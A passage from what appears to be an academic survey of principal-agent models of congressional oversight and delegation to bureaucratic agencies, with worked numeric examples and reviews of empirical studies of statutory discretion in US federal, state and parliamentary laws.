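An agency with an easy project is tempted to call it difficult so that it can collect a large reward for savings that took little effort. Overseers can reduce this temptation by asking for less effort from agencies that report difficult projects and paying them less, but difficult projects then cost more than they need to. A single overseer would weigh this loss against the savings from smaller rewards. When there are two overseers, each makes the same calculation but ignores the loss it causes the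 other, so they ask for too little effort.

Gailmard expresses this in three equations. Let θ be what the project would cost without any effort, ξ the savings from effort, and e(ξ) the burden of that effort on the agency. The committees bear shares s₁ and s₂ of the project's cost. F(θ) is the probability that the true figure is θ or lower, and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. The agency's effort then satisfies:

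- Overseers who know θ: e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂
- One overseer who does not know θ: e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂ − [F(θ)/f(θ)] e″(ξ)
- Two overseers who do not know θ: e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂ − 2[F(θ)/f(θ)] e″(ξ)

The term that reduces effort is twice as large with two uninformed overseers as with one. Suppose the committees together bear the whole cost, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 64 million dollars, and saving ξ million imposes a burden of ξ²/20 on the agency. If θ is 62 million, the agency saves 10 million under informed overseers, 8 million under one uninformed overseer and 6 million under two. The agency gains slack, but the content of policy does not change.

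If the committees know θ, having two of them does no harm. If they don't, they can try to learn it through an audit, but audits are costly. Gailmard assumes that both committees see the result, since committees follow each other's work and much oversight is on the public record. Each committee may therefore wait for the other to run the audit.

Suppose knowing θ is worth 10 to each of two committees and an audit always succeeds. If the audit costs less than 10, one committee will buy it. If it costs more than 20, their joint benefit, neither should. Too little oversight occurs only when the cost is between 10 and 20. At 15, for example, the committees should buy the audit, but neither will pay 15 for a benefit of 10. Gailmard concludes that scholars who thought Congress neglected oversight and those who thought it did enough could both be right, for audits with different costs.

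Better audits can make the committees worse off. Suppose an audit costs 2 and may fail to reveal anything, and that one committee's audit can succeed even if the other's fails. A second audit is useful only when the first one fails. If each has a 70 per cent chance of success, a second audit adds 21 percentage points to the chance of learning θ. This is worth 2.1 to the committee that pays for it, so both committees audit. If the success rate rises to 75 per cent, a second audit is worth only 1.875, and one committee stops.

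| Chance that an audit succeeds | Audits carried out | Chance of learning θ | Joint gain after paying for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 91% | 14.2 |
| 75% | 1 | 75% | 13.0 |
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 14.0 |
| 85% | 1 | 85% | 15.0 |

At a success rate of 75 per cent, a second audit would still be worth 3.75 to the two committees together, above its cost of 2. The committees do not recover their earlier gain until the rate passes 81 per cent.

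Making oversight a more important part of each committee's job does not solve the problem either, because each audit becomes more valuable both to the committee that conducts it and to the other committee, which benefits without doing the work. Gailmard cites consistent evidence from Joel Aberbach's 1990 book on congressional oversight. Committees that specialised in oversight had less developed information networks, and used them less effectively, than committees that wrote legislation or budgets. More promising remedies include trading favours for oversight duties, or having party leaders enforce a division of labour. Gailmard also suggests that Congress may have expanded committee staff in 1946 partly to make oversight easier for each committee.

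These results depend on the committees sharing what they learn, and on the information being hard to get from anyone else. Fire alarms would solve much of the problem if affected groups knew θ, but they may not know how much a customs programme should cost. Gailmard leaves open what would happen if committees did not share their findings.

Rivalry could improve oversight in this model. Gailmard allows for private benefits, such as the publicity a committee gets from exposing waste. If an audit costs 12 and knowing θ is worth 10 to each committee, neither will pay for it alone. But if one committee also expects publicity worth 3, it will. A committee whose party opposes the president may value such publicity more than one whose party supports him. Divided government might then increase scrutiny of an agency while making a corrective law harder to pass.

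### Why a new law may not restore the old bargain

Lawmakers who discover drift can try to reverse it with a new law, but they will fail if the agency's policy lies inside the gridlock interval. McCubbins and colleagues showed that even when lawmakers can pass a new law, it will usually differ from the old one, because the agency's policy changes which bills can win a majority.

In their example, a three-member legislature decides on two issues at once, such as how strictly to limit pollution and how far to protect established factories against new ones. One member acts as the committee and is the only one who can propose bills, which the others can only accept or reject. A bill needs two votes, so the committee seeks the support of whichever other member is less satisfied with current policy, because that member will accept a bill closer to the committee's ideal point.

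Suppose the ideal points of the committee, Member 1 and Member 2 are all 60 units from each other. Current policy is 40 units from Member 1 and 30 from Member 2, so the committee forms a coalition with Member 1. It proposes a bill on the straight line between its ideal point and Member 1's, 40 units from Member 1 and 20 from itself. A tiny concession is enough to win Member 1's vote. The agency then carries out a different policy, 30 units from Member 1 and 35 from Member 2. Member 2 is now the less satisfied of the two, so the committee forms its next coalition with Member 2.

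| | Distance from the original law | Distance from the agency's policy | Distance from the corrective law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Member 1 | 40 | 30 | 52 |
| Member 2 | 53 | 35 | 35 |

The committee cannot restore the original law, because both other members now prefer the agency's policy. The corrective law leaves the committee somewhat worse off than the original law did, and Member 1 much worse off. The coalition can break up even if no one changes their views or overlooks what the agency is doing. The example gives the committee unusual power, since members of Congress can usually amend a bill, but McCubbins and colleagues expect similar results under other rules.

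They illustrate the argument with air pollution. After Congress passed the Clean Air Amendments of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency decided that regions with very clean air could let it get dirtier, as long as it still met national standards. The Sierra Club sued, and in 1972 a federal district court ruled that the agency had to reject state plans that allowed clean air to deteriorate. The agency issued rules to prevent this in 1974, and the administration proposed a law to remove the requirement. The House and Senate disagreed about how strict the rules should be, and in 1977 Congress enacted basically the same policy that the court and the agency had created.

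McCubbins and colleagues argue that the court had surprised Congress, and that the new policy then survived because at least one of the House, the Senate and the president preferred it. They infer these preferences partly from the places legislators represented. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the House committee came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest, where strict rules for clean regions would discourage factories from moving away. Nine of the 15 members of the Senate committee came from largely rural states, which might want those factories. Congress would also have enacted the policy in 1977 if it had intended it all along, though the five years of argument make this less likely. The case shows how a new policy can survive, but here a court had changed the policy, against the agency's own reading of the law.

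### Rules that do the work in advance

Because later correction is unreliable, McCubbins and colleagues expect lawmakers to restrict an agency from the start. Members of the enacting coalition share a reason to do this even if they want different policies. Each fears that the others will press the agency to abandon the bargain, and none wants the agency to choose whom to please. Disagreement among overseers can therefore lead lawmakers to write tighter limits into the statute.

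Lawmakers often cannot write the exact policy into the statute. The best limit on a pollutant, for example, may depend on research that nobody has done yet. But lawmakers may know whose interests should count, and they can write procedures that make the agency consider those interests.

Some procedures give lawmakers more warning than ordinary notice and comment. In formal rulemaking, which Congress requires for some decisions, the agency must also hold a trial-like hearing with witnesses and cross-examination. It must then justify its choice with substantial evidence and explain why it rejected the alternatives. If the agency recruits support for a policy before going through these steps, a court can treat this as a sign that the agency had already made up its mind and overturn the rule.

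Delay is valuable because the old policy remains in force while lawmakers respond. Once a new policy takes effect, the people who benefit from it will defend it. Before then, members of the coalition can agree to stop any departure from the bargain, including those that some members might have liked. Because an appropriations bill covers many programmes, lawmakers can attach several spending bans to it, so that each lawmaker gives up a few welcome changes in return for stopping many unwelcome ones.

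The burden of proof can decide a policy when evidence is uncertain. Suppose researchers study 100 new substances and find that 30 are safe and 20 are dangerous, but cannot tell whether the other 50 are safe. If manufacturers have to prove safety, as they do with drugs, they can sell 30 of the substances. If the agency has to prove danger, as it did with chemicals when McCubbins and colleagues wrote, manufacturers can sell 80. Lawmakers can choose between these results without knowing anything about any particular substance.

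Deck-stacking means using procedures to give favoured groups more influence over an agency's decisions. Congress can require the agency to consult a committee that includes these groups, pay the groups' costs of taking part, or let someone outside the agency set its agenda. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) discussed outside control of the agenda at two safety regulators, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and OSHA. The aim is to recreate the balance of pressures that existed when the law passed, so that the agency reaches roughly the decisions that the coalition behind the law would have made.

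If the favoured groups later want something different, the agency's policy should change to match without a new law. McCubbins and colleagues compare this to an autopilot. If a group disappears or loses interest, policy may drift away from what it once wanted, but they argue that politicians will not mind, having cared about the policy only for the group's sake.

Courts can enforce procedures set in advance even when the overseers are deadlocked, and lawmakers must pass a new law to remove them from a statute. An agency whose overseers cannot agree may therefore be safe from new legislation but still have to follow the procedures of a coalition that broke up decades ago.

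### Whom the procedures help

Asimow doubts that Congress designed most rulemaking procedures for political control. He found no trace of this purpose in the legislative history of the Administrative Procedure Act, and thinks a simpler explanation is that Congress wanted accurate and acceptable rules at a reasonable cost. Legislators might keep quiet about wanting to favour their supporters, so their silence is weak evidence against political control. He accepts that some of the extra procedures in particular statutes favour certain groups, but suggests that Congress added others to console the losers, who hoped to slow the agency down.

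He also argues that notice and comment is poorly suited to protecting a bargain. Groups that opposed the original law have the same right to comment as groups that supported it. When someone raises an alarm, the current Congress decides how to respond, and its majority may be glad to see the old bargain fail. Fire alarms may then do little to prevent coalitional drift, or may even encourage it. Sometimes there is no bargain to protect, because lawmakers chose vague wording to avoid resolving their disagreement.

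Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested deck-stacking on a major reform of how Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, paid physicians. The reform raised fees for some physicians and lowered them for others. If notice and comment had stacked the deck as the theory predicts, the agency that ran Medicare would have been more responsive to the physicians Congress meant to help. Balla found that it was more responsive to those who expected their fees to fall.

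This is good evidence against the claim that notice and comment automatically favours the winners of a legislative battle. Balla cautions that Congress could still have influenced the agency by other means. His result also does not rule out deck-stacking through stronger procedures, such as reserved seats on an advisory committee. Asimow's objection about equal access applies most strongly to notice and comment.

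Rui de Figueiredo, Pablo Spiller and Santiago Urbiztondo instead treat procedures as sources of information in *An Informational Perspective on Administrative Procedures* (1999). On this view, a comment from an opponent may be useful because opponents know things that supporters would rather leave out. For example, physicians who expect a pay cut have a reason to look for mistakes in the new fee schedule. In a study like Balla's, an agency that corrected those mistakes would look responsive to the physicians who lost out, even if it had kept to the purpose of the law. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how good the comments were as well as who sent them.

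### What control costs in expertise

Procedures that keep an agency close to the coalition's wishes can also prevent it from using what it knows. Kathleen Bawn's *Political Control versus Expertise* (1995) models this trade-off. In the model, legislators are uncertain about what an agency will want to do and how a policy will work. Giving the agency more independence lets its experts reduce the uncertainty about how the policy will work, but makes the agency's aims harder to predict.

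A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off between political and technical error. Suppose that legislators' loss is the square of the distance between the result they want and the one they get, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. An independent agency typically misses by 15 points because of its own aims and by 5 because of technical mistakes, for an average loss of 225 + 25 = 250. Tight procedures reduce the political error to 5 points but raise the technical error to 20, because officials have less freedom to act on new evidence. The loss is then 25 + 400 = 425, so legislators should prefer independence. If tight procedures raised the technical error only to 10 points, the loss would be 25 + 100 = 125, and legislators should prefer control.

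If Bawn is right, it is risky to judge legislators' control by the number of procedures in a statute, because they may have wanted only a few loose ones. Asimow warns that lawmakers who took fire alarms as their guide might demand repeated rounds of comment, longer hearings and detailed replies to every objection. He urges them to resist this, because each step would add to the cost of making a rule.

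## Models of expertise: when a principal trades control for knowledge

Lawmakers can also guard against drift by choosing an agent they trust. According to the ally principle, a principal grants more discretion to agents whose aims are closer to its own. In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) write that theories of delegation in public law universally assume this principle as an axiom of institutional design, but they argue that it fails in many historical cases.

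The ally principle covers both which agent to choose and how much discretion to give an agent already in place. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, warns against treating these as one decision. In the simplest models, an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's is both the better choice and the one who should get more discretion, but in other models these can be different agents.

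### A ceiling on an expert

Suppose the right policy, t, depends on facts that only an agency can find out, such as how dangerous a chemical is. Congress, treated here as a single principal, knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 3, where higher numbers mean stricter rules. Congress wants policy to equal t, while the agency wants a stricter policy, t + 1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants.

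If Congress sets policy itself, its best choice is 0, and its expected loss is the variance of t, which is 6²/12 = 3. If it gives the agency full discretion, policy is always one point too strict, but the loss is only 1, so Congress gains by delegating.

Congress can do better still by setting a ceiling of 2. The agency then chooses t + 1 whenever t is below 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, and Congress loses 1. When t is above 1, the agency has to stop at 2. The right policy in those cases lies between 1 and 3, so the ceiling is correct on average, and the average loss is 1/3. The overall loss is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/3), or about 0.78.

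A ceiling of 1 would constrain the agency whenever t was above 0. The right policy would average 1.5 in those cases, so the ceiling would be too low. A ceiling of 2.5 would constrain the agency only when t was above 1.5. The right policy would average 2.25 in those cases, so the ceiling would be too high. More generally, if the agency wants t + b and b is between 0 and 1.5, the best ceiling is 3 − b, and Congress's expected loss is b² − 4b³/9.

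| The agency wants | Loss with full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss with best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | None needed | 0 |
| t + 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| t + 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 |
| t + 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 |
| t + 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Both parts of the ally principle hold here, since Congress loses less with a closer agency and gives it a higher ceiling. Giving an agency at t + 2 full discretion would be worse for Congress than not delegating, but with a ceiling of 1 Congress still gains from the agency's knowledge. An agency at t + 3 always wants at least 0, so a ceiling of 0 leaves it no real choice.

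Congress gives the agency more discretion when it is less certain about t. If t could be anywhere between −6 and 6, Congress would lose 12 by setting policy itself, and it would raise the ceiling for an agency that prefers t + 1 from 2 to 5. If t ranged only from −1.5 to 1.5, Congress would lose 0.75 by setting policy itself, less than it would lose by giving the agency full discretion. The best ceiling would be 0.5, which would reduce the loss to 0.56.

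These results also hold only if Congress leaves the agency's choice alone. If an agency with full discretion sets policy at 1, Congress can infer that t is 0 and will want to lower policy to 0. An agency that expects this will exaggerate, and Congress will learn less from the agency's choice.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion. Squared losses make Congress risk-averse, because one large error hurts it more than several small ones, but in the example Congress would gain from delegating even if it did not want insurance against large errors. If its loss were simply the distance from t, it would lose 1.5 on average by acting alone and 1 by delegating fully to the agency at t + 1. If its loss were the square root of that distance, it would rather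 gamble on a large error than accept a certain moderate one, yet it would still lose about 1.15 on average by acting alone and 1 by delegating.

A more important assumption in most models is that uncertainty is fixed, so the same unknown t affects every policy equally. Bendor and Meirowitz found that surprisingly many results depend on this. In practice, lawmakers often know more about a policy they have already tried than about one they have not. If Congress knew that an existing policy was 0.8 points from what it wanted, it would lose 0.64 by keeping that policy, less than the 0.78 it would lose by delegating with the best ceiling, however little it knew about the alternatives.

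The ally principle also requires agents to be equally well informed. According to Jo, Bendor and Meirowitz find that the principle holds when agents have full information, but can fail when they lack it or differ in ability. Suppose one agency shares Congress's aims exactly but typically misjudges t by 1.5, while another knows t and wants t + 1. With full discretion, the ally produces a loss of 2.25 and the biased expert a loss of 1.

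Small differences in aims may not matter if few policies could be right. If t can only be −1 or 1, Congress can allow just those two policies. An agency that wants t + 0.9 still chooses correctly each time, so it is as useful as a perfect ally. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann 2009) shows more generally that the ally principle can fail for small changes in bias when the number of possible situations is limited. At intermediate levels of bias, the principal prefers to appoint an amateur. As the number of situations grows, the best limits on the agent approach those in the standard model.

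Sometimes a principal wants an agent with different aims because it does not trust itself to keep a commitment. A government tempted to cut interest rates before elections may do better with central bankers who dislike inflation more than it does. *Theories of Delegation* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond 2001) surveys models in which delegation helps a principal overcome such problems.

Jo finds a different reason not to put an ally at the head of an agency. Most models treat an agency as one person, but a politically appointed head has to work with civil servants he cannot easily dismiss. In Jo's model, the civil servants propose a policy, and the head can change it only by spending time and effort. Both know t.

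Suppose Congress wants policy t, the civil servants want t + 3, and the head will step in only if their policy is more than 1 point from the one he wants. If the head also wants t, the civil servants will choose t + 1. If he wants t − 1, they will choose t. Congress therefore gains from a head whose bias offsets that of the civil servants.

Congress may not know an agency's preferences. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu 2026) models this problem with a principal who judges each set of permitted actions by its worst possible result. When policy lies on a single line, the best set is always an interval, so the best limits are still a floor and a ceiling. In the example, if the agency might want anything between t − 2 and t + 2, the range that gives Congress the best worst case is −1 to 1. An agency that shared Congress's preferences exactly would face the same limits as the most distant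 one, because Congress could not tell them apart.

When policy has one dimension, even a slight bias calls for a ceiling on the agent's choices. But Alonso and colleagues find that when policy has many dimensions, a principal should give an agent unrestricted discretion on all of them if the two agree on enough of them. This is a version of the ally principle for agents whose aims mostly match the principal's.

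### Who takes the trouble to learn

The agency in these examples already knows t. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) ask why an official would make the effort to learn it. Much of what officials learn, such as the details of one programme or an agency's records system, has little value to other employers. An official who spends years learning it may gain nothing from the effort if he loses his job or his superiors use the knowledge for policies he dislikes.

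In their model, officials are either zealots, who care about policy, or slackers, who care only about pay. The legislature cannot tell which type it has hired and cannot pay extra for expertise. In the first of two periods, the legislature sets the official's discretion, and he decides whether to acquire expertise and then makes policy. He can then take a better-paid job elsewhere or try to stay, and his probability of being able to stay represents job security. When the legislature sets his discretion for the second period, it knows whether he became an expert.

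Slackers never acquire expertise, because they do not value discretion and plan to leave anyway. Zealots may acquire it if it will give them more control over policy. The legislature does not need to promise this reward, because once an official is an expert, giving him discretion is in the legislature's own interest.

Using the earlier numbers and ignoring pay, suppose that a zealot wants t + 1, that learning is as bad for him as a loss of 3, and that he can use his knowledge only in the second period. If policy stays at 0, he loses 4 on average. As an expert under a ceiling of 2, he loses only 0.44, a gain of 3.56. Learning is therefore worthwhile if his chance of keeping the job is above 84 per cent. A slacker would gain nothing even if he were certain to keep the job.

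Gailmard and Patty find only two possible outcomes. Under what they call clerkship, the legislature grants no discretion, nobody becomes an expert, and everyone leaves after the first period. Under politicised competence, zealots become experts and try to stay, and the legislature accepts some drift in return for their knowledge. Clerkship can be the better choice when policy is simple or when officials' aims are very far from the legislature's.

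A legislature would most like a neutral expert. A "slacker", an official with no policy aims of his own, would carry out its wishes faithfully if he had expertise, but he has no reason to acquire it. The experts available to a legislature have usually become experts because they care about policy. If so, a legislature that gives officials secure jobs and broad authority helps create the conflict between their aims and its own.

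Distance between the two sides also has opposing effects, which complicates the ally principle. A more extreme zealot moves policy further from what the legislature wants, but he is easier to motivate because he has more to lose if someone else takes over. Zealots have less reason to learn when there are many of them, because each can leave the work to a successor who shares his commitment.

The finding that neutral expertise is impossible depends on the limits Gailmard and Patty place on pay. A slacker might well become an expert if a bonus covered the effort. They reply that the American civil service has offered few such rewards, and that bonuses would not help if the legislature could not observe who had become an expert. In that case, discretion would still attract zealots. Their argument is strongest for knowledge specific to one agency and hard to test, and weaker for skills such as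 accounting that other employers also value.

### Agencies that miss their targets

In *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, Huber and McCarty (2004) study agencies with low capacity, meaning agencies that often fail to achieve what they attempt. A related chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, gives the example of a pension office that adopts clear rules but whose staff pay ineligible people, refuse eligible ones, or do not come to work.

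In the chapter's model, officials aim at a policy, and the result lands within Ω points of it on either side, with small errors more likely than large ones. A statute sets upper and lower limits, and officials risk a penalty if the result falls outside them. The legislature sees the result but not the policy officials were aiming at. Officials can therefore break the law by accident when they try to obey it, or comply by luck when they ignore it. Low capacity weakens the connection between obeying and avoiding punishment.

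This restricts what a statute can achieve. Let π be the expected penalty for a result outside the limits. The legislature or president sometimes imposes a policy directly, so let θ be twice the probability that the officials' action decides the final policy. As long as π is smaller than θΩ², a statute can move the officials' aim at most π/(θΩ) from their ideal point.

Suppose officials want a policy of 5, the expected penalty is 2, and their own action decides policy half the time, so θ is 1. A statute can make the officials aim as low as 4 if errors can be as large as 2 points, but only as low as 4.5 if errors can be as large as 4 points.

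A stricter law will not help and may make matters worse. With errors of up to 2 points, the officials aim at 4 when the ceiling is 4. If the legislature lowers the ceiling to 3.5, they aim at 4.5, and if the ceiling is 3, they ignore the law and aim at 5. They would probably break such a strict law even if they made some effort to comply, so a small concession would reduce the risk of punishment too little to be worth making.

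A legislature may therefore have to give a less capable agency more room to get any compliance from it. Jo points out that this separates the two parts of the ally principle, since the legislature in Huber and McCarty's model prefers an agency with closer aims but gives more discretion to one with more distant aims. In such a case, a researcher would be wrong to read a broad statute as a sign of trust.

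Low capacity can also persist. The model in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004) implies that when capacity is low, politicians have little incentive to improve the bureaucracy or other institutions that good policymaking needs, such as courts.

The chapter's formula unexpectedly implies that a statute can constrain an agency more when another overseer is more likely to set policy himself. Suppose the president becomes more likely to impose a policy directly, so that the officials' own action decides the outcome only a quarter of the time. With errors of up to 4 points, a statute can then bring their aim down to 4 instead of 4.5. The officials have less to lose by obeying because their choice matters less. The legislature may still be worse off, since the president will impose his own policy more often.

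### An ally of one is a stranger to the other

With one principal, it is clear who counts as an ally. Suppose the president wants t + 2 while Congress still wants t, and both must agree to any delegation. If they write a fixed policy into law, they might settle on 1, halfway between their expected ideal points, and each would lose 4. They could instead give full discretion to an agency that knows t.

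| Arrangement | Congress's loss | President's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy of 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agency that wants t | 0 | 4 |
| Agency that wants t + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agency that wants t + 2 | 4 | 0 |

The agency whose preferences lie between those of the two principals leaves both 3 points better off than the fixed policy does. An agency that shares one principal's preferences leaves the other no better off.

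If the president instead wanted t + 4, the halfway policy would be 2, and each side would lose 7. An agency at t + 2 would cut each loss to 4, so its knowledge would still be worth 3 points to each side. But Congress would now reject any agency beyond about t + 2.65, and the president would reject any below about t + 1.35. In this example, disagreement therefore leaves fewer agents whom both principals would accept, ruling out those at either extreme first, but it does not make expertise less valuable.

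In American government, however, the president nominates agency heads, while Congress does much to set the limits they work within. Suppose the president wants t + 2 and can appoint any official, and Congress then sets a ceiling. If he appoints someone who shares his aims exactly, Congress sets the ceiling at 1, and the average loss is 2.22 for Congress and 3.56 for the president. If he appoints someone who wants t + 1, Congress raises the ceiling to 2, and the average loss falls to 0.78 for Congress and 2.11 for the president. This appointee, halfway between the president and Congress, is the president's best choice.

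Gibbs and Judd (2025) find something similar in a model of bargaining, where a principal picks a representative to negotiate policy with others. A principal may want a representative who is closer to the other negotiators than the principal is, but never one who is further away. For a wide range of principals, the best representative is biased towards a central position. The representative's moderation changes what the people who can veto a proposal will accept. This mechanism differs from the ceiling in this example, but in both cases a principal would do worse by choosing its closest ally.

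The arrangement fails if the president can replace the moderate after Congress has set the ceiling at 2. Appointing someone who wants t + 2 would cut the president's loss from 2.11 to 1.5 and raise Congress's from 0.78 to 2.5. If Congress expects this, it will set the ceiling at 1 from the start, which leaves both sides worse off than if the moderate's job were secure. Free removal can therefore reduce the discretion a president's appointees receive. This supports Epstein and O'Halloran's prediction that Congress delegates less to a president of the other party, and it suggests that the effect should be smaller for agencies whose heads the president cannot easily dismiss.

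A second principal can also make delegation more credible. Congress cannot easily take back the discretion it has granted if the president would veto the change, so the agency has less reason to hide what it knows. By the same logic, the zealots in Gailmard and Patty's model should be more willing to acquire expertise when deadlock protects the authority it will bring them. But deadlock does little to protect an official whom the president can remove or place under political appointees without Congress.

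Lawmakers may not know which of two opposed factions will control the agency next. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet model this case and find that the best grant of authority has a floor and a cap, so the executive can respond to moderate changes in circumstances but not to extreme ones. The size of the range balances flexibility against the policymaker's bias and what they call political risk, the policy variation caused only by a change in who holds power.

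In the example, suppose one faction wants t + 1 and the other wants t − 1. Congress should allow any policy between −2 and 2, and will lose 0.78 whichever faction wins. If the factions move apart to t + 2 and t − 2, the best range shrinks to between −1 and 1, and the loss rises to 2.22. The agency gets half as much discretion, although the subject it regulates and Congress's aims have not changed.

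## Statutes as evidence: how much discretion divided lawmakers grant

Models of delegation predict that Congress will give an agency less discretion when it expects the executive to use that discretion for its own aims. Statutes are public, so researchers can test this by comparing laws written when the legislature and executive agreed with laws written when they were in conflict. They first need a way to measure discretion from a law's text.

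### The discretion index

Epstein and O'Halloran expected lawmakers to delegate less under divided government, more on complex subjects, and more when the committee handling a bill was unrepresentative of the whole chamber.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested these predictions on 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992. Most came from a list that the political scientist David Mayhew had compiled to find out whether divided government produces fewer important laws, and he concluded that it makes little difference. Mayhew chose laws that newspapers called important in their year-end reviews, and added others that historians and political observers later judged to have lasting importance.

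For each law, Epstein and O'Halloran took a published summary and counted the major provisions. The share of these that gave the executive discretionary authority is the delegation ratio, r. They then checked the law for 14 kinds of constraint, such as an expiry date, a spending limit, a duty to report, a public hearing or a need for Congress's approval. If k of the 14 kinds appear, the law's discretion score is:

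d = r − r × (k/14)

Suppose 10 of a law's 40 major provisions delegate authority, and the law contains 7 kinds of constraint. Its delegation ratio is 0.25, and the constraints halve that to give a score of 0.125. A law that delegates in every provision and imposes no constraints scores 1.

The average score was only 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and most of these dealt with taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. Only nine laws scored above 0.5.

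Laws passed under divided government scored 0.04 lower on discretion than those passed under unified government, after Epstein and O'Halloran allowed for the type of committee and the complexity of the subject. This is about a fifth of the average score. In a law of average length, with 45 major provisions, it amounts to roughly two fewer provisions that delegate without constraint. The score also fell by a little under 0.02 when the opposing party's lead in seats grew by 10 percentage points.

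The estimate is less secure than its statistical significance suggests. Party control can change only at elections, and the laws come from just 23 Congresses. Laws from the same Congress may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to party. Average discretion also fell over these decades, mainly because Congress added more constraints, while divided government became more common, occurring in 4 of the 11 Congresses before 1969 and 10 of the 12 after that. The article's regressions include no time trend, so the estimated effect of divided government may include part of a general decline. Two of the exceptions are consistent with this. Congress granted unusually much discretion in Richard Nixon's first two years, under divided government, and unusually little throughout Jimmy Carter's presidency, under unified Democratic government.

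### Who receives the authority

A Congress that distrusts the president can also delegate to someone he does not control. Epstein and O'Halloran explain in *Delegating Powers* (1999) how it did this in 1988, when a Democratic Congress and a Republican administration wanted to close surplus military bases. Members feared that an ordinary bill would spare powerful legislators' districts, and that the defence secretary, if given the choice, would pick bases in Democratic districts. Two years later a new secretary, Dick Cheney, proposed a list on which Democratic districts would have taken over 99 per cent of the job losses.

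Congress let a commission of 12 members choose which military bases to close, and required that at least half of its staff come from outside the Defense Department. The secretary of defense could accept or reject the commission's list but not amend it. If he accepted it, the closures would go ahead unless both chambers passed a resolution against them, which the president could veto. Disagreement among the overseers would therefore have protected the list. The commission proposed closing 86 bases and reorganising 54 others, and the House voted overwhelmingly to let the list stand.

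In this case, Congress delegated a difficult and politically risky decision under divided government because it had found an agent outside the president's department. The discretion index measures how much authority a law grants, and it weights that authority the same whether it goes to a cabinet secretary or an independent commission. A high score therefore does not show that lawmakers trusted the president.

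### Counting words in state laws

Congress's staff, procedures and powers change slowly, which makes it hard to tell how they affect the laws it writes. American state legislatures differ much more from one another, and Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001) used these differences in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* to study when lawmakers act on their distrust of an agency.

They argue that distrust gives lawmakers a reason to write detailed instructions, but that lawmakers also need the time and knowledge to write them and enough agreement among themselves to pass a bill. Even then, lawmakers may not bother if they have an easier means of control, such as the legislative veto, which some states have kept.

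Huber and colleagues studied laws from 1995 and 1996 on medical care under Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans that states run within federal guidelines. Every state had reason to act, because Medicaid payments had more than tripled between 1987 and 1996 and the federal government had made it easier to depart from its rules. The researchers counted the words that each of 48 states added to its law. Together the states added over 1.1 million words, with individual states ranging from 216 in South Dakota to 277,496 in California.

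Two bills on managed care, in which a plan organises and limits patients' treatment, illustrate why a bill's length can be used to measure lawmakers' control over an agency. Alaska's bill, at just over 600 words, required the health department to design at least two pilot projects and let the department decide which patients had to join. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words for a similar purpose, and specified who should enrol, how the state should notify them and where clinics should be.

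The researchers used legislators' pay to measure capacity, since well-paid legislators can work full time and tend to stay long enough to learn a subject. The table shows their estimates for the 38 states outside the South. Each estimate is the number of words that one kind of divided government added or removed, compared with a state where one party controlled both chambers and the governorship.

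| Legislators' annual pay | Both chambers oppose the governor, no legislative veto | Both chambers oppose the governor, with a legislative veto | Each party controls one chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −2,400 | −27,900 | −14,900 |
| $20,000 | +20,100 | −5,400 | −9,800 |
| $30,000 | +42,600 | +17,100 | −4,700 |
| $40,000 | +65,100 | +39,600 | +400 |

These differences are large relative to the 24,681 words the average state added. Legislatures united against the governor wrote more words than those under unified government only where members earned above about $11,000, as they did in 29 of the 48 states. Where legislatures had a legislative veto, the threshold was about $22,400, apparently because legislators who could cancel a rule later saw less need to prevent it with detailed statutes.

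Huber and colleagues expected any form of divided government to produce more detailed statutes than unified government. They expected a weaker effect when each party held one chamber, because the chamber that shares the governor's party has reason to resist instructions that constrain his agencies. Their estimates instead imply fewer words under a split legislature than under unified government, except in the six best-paid legislatures. These estimates are imprecise, and a split legislature may also write less simply because it passes fewer bills.

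Epstein and O'Halloran's result does not separate these cases, because they counted government as divided whenever the president's party did not control both chambers. Their figure of 0.04 therefore averages Congresses united against the president with those of 1981 to 1986, when Republicans held the Senate under Ronald Reagan and Democrats held the House. If split legislatures write looser laws, the average understates how tightly a united, hostile Congress restricts an agency.

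The state laws did not support the idea that lawmakers write more detail when they fear losing power. Close electoral competition, small majorities and frequent changes of party control did not predict longer laws. Lawmakers in every state might still have worried about coalitional drift, and a comparison between states cannot detect a fear that all of them share. Terry Moe, whose argument Huber and colleagues were testing, thought that uncertainty about keeping power was always present in politics.

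The results were weaker when the researchers included the South, and they found no support for their theory in the southern states alone. They attribute this to southern Democrats, whose views were closer to those of Republicans, so control by different parties did not reliably mean conflict over policy. This explanation is plausible, and they gave it as their reason for analysing the other states separately. The clearest evidence therefore covers only 38 states, one policy and two years.

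### Laws in parliamentary democracies

In a parliamentary system, the cabinet depends on the legislature's support, so the two cannot oppose each other as an American president and Congress can. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, extended the research to labour laws in 19 parliamentary democracies. No single issue required all these countries to legislate at the same time, as Medicaid had in the United States, so Huber and Shipan needed another way to keep differences in subject matter from distorting the comparison.

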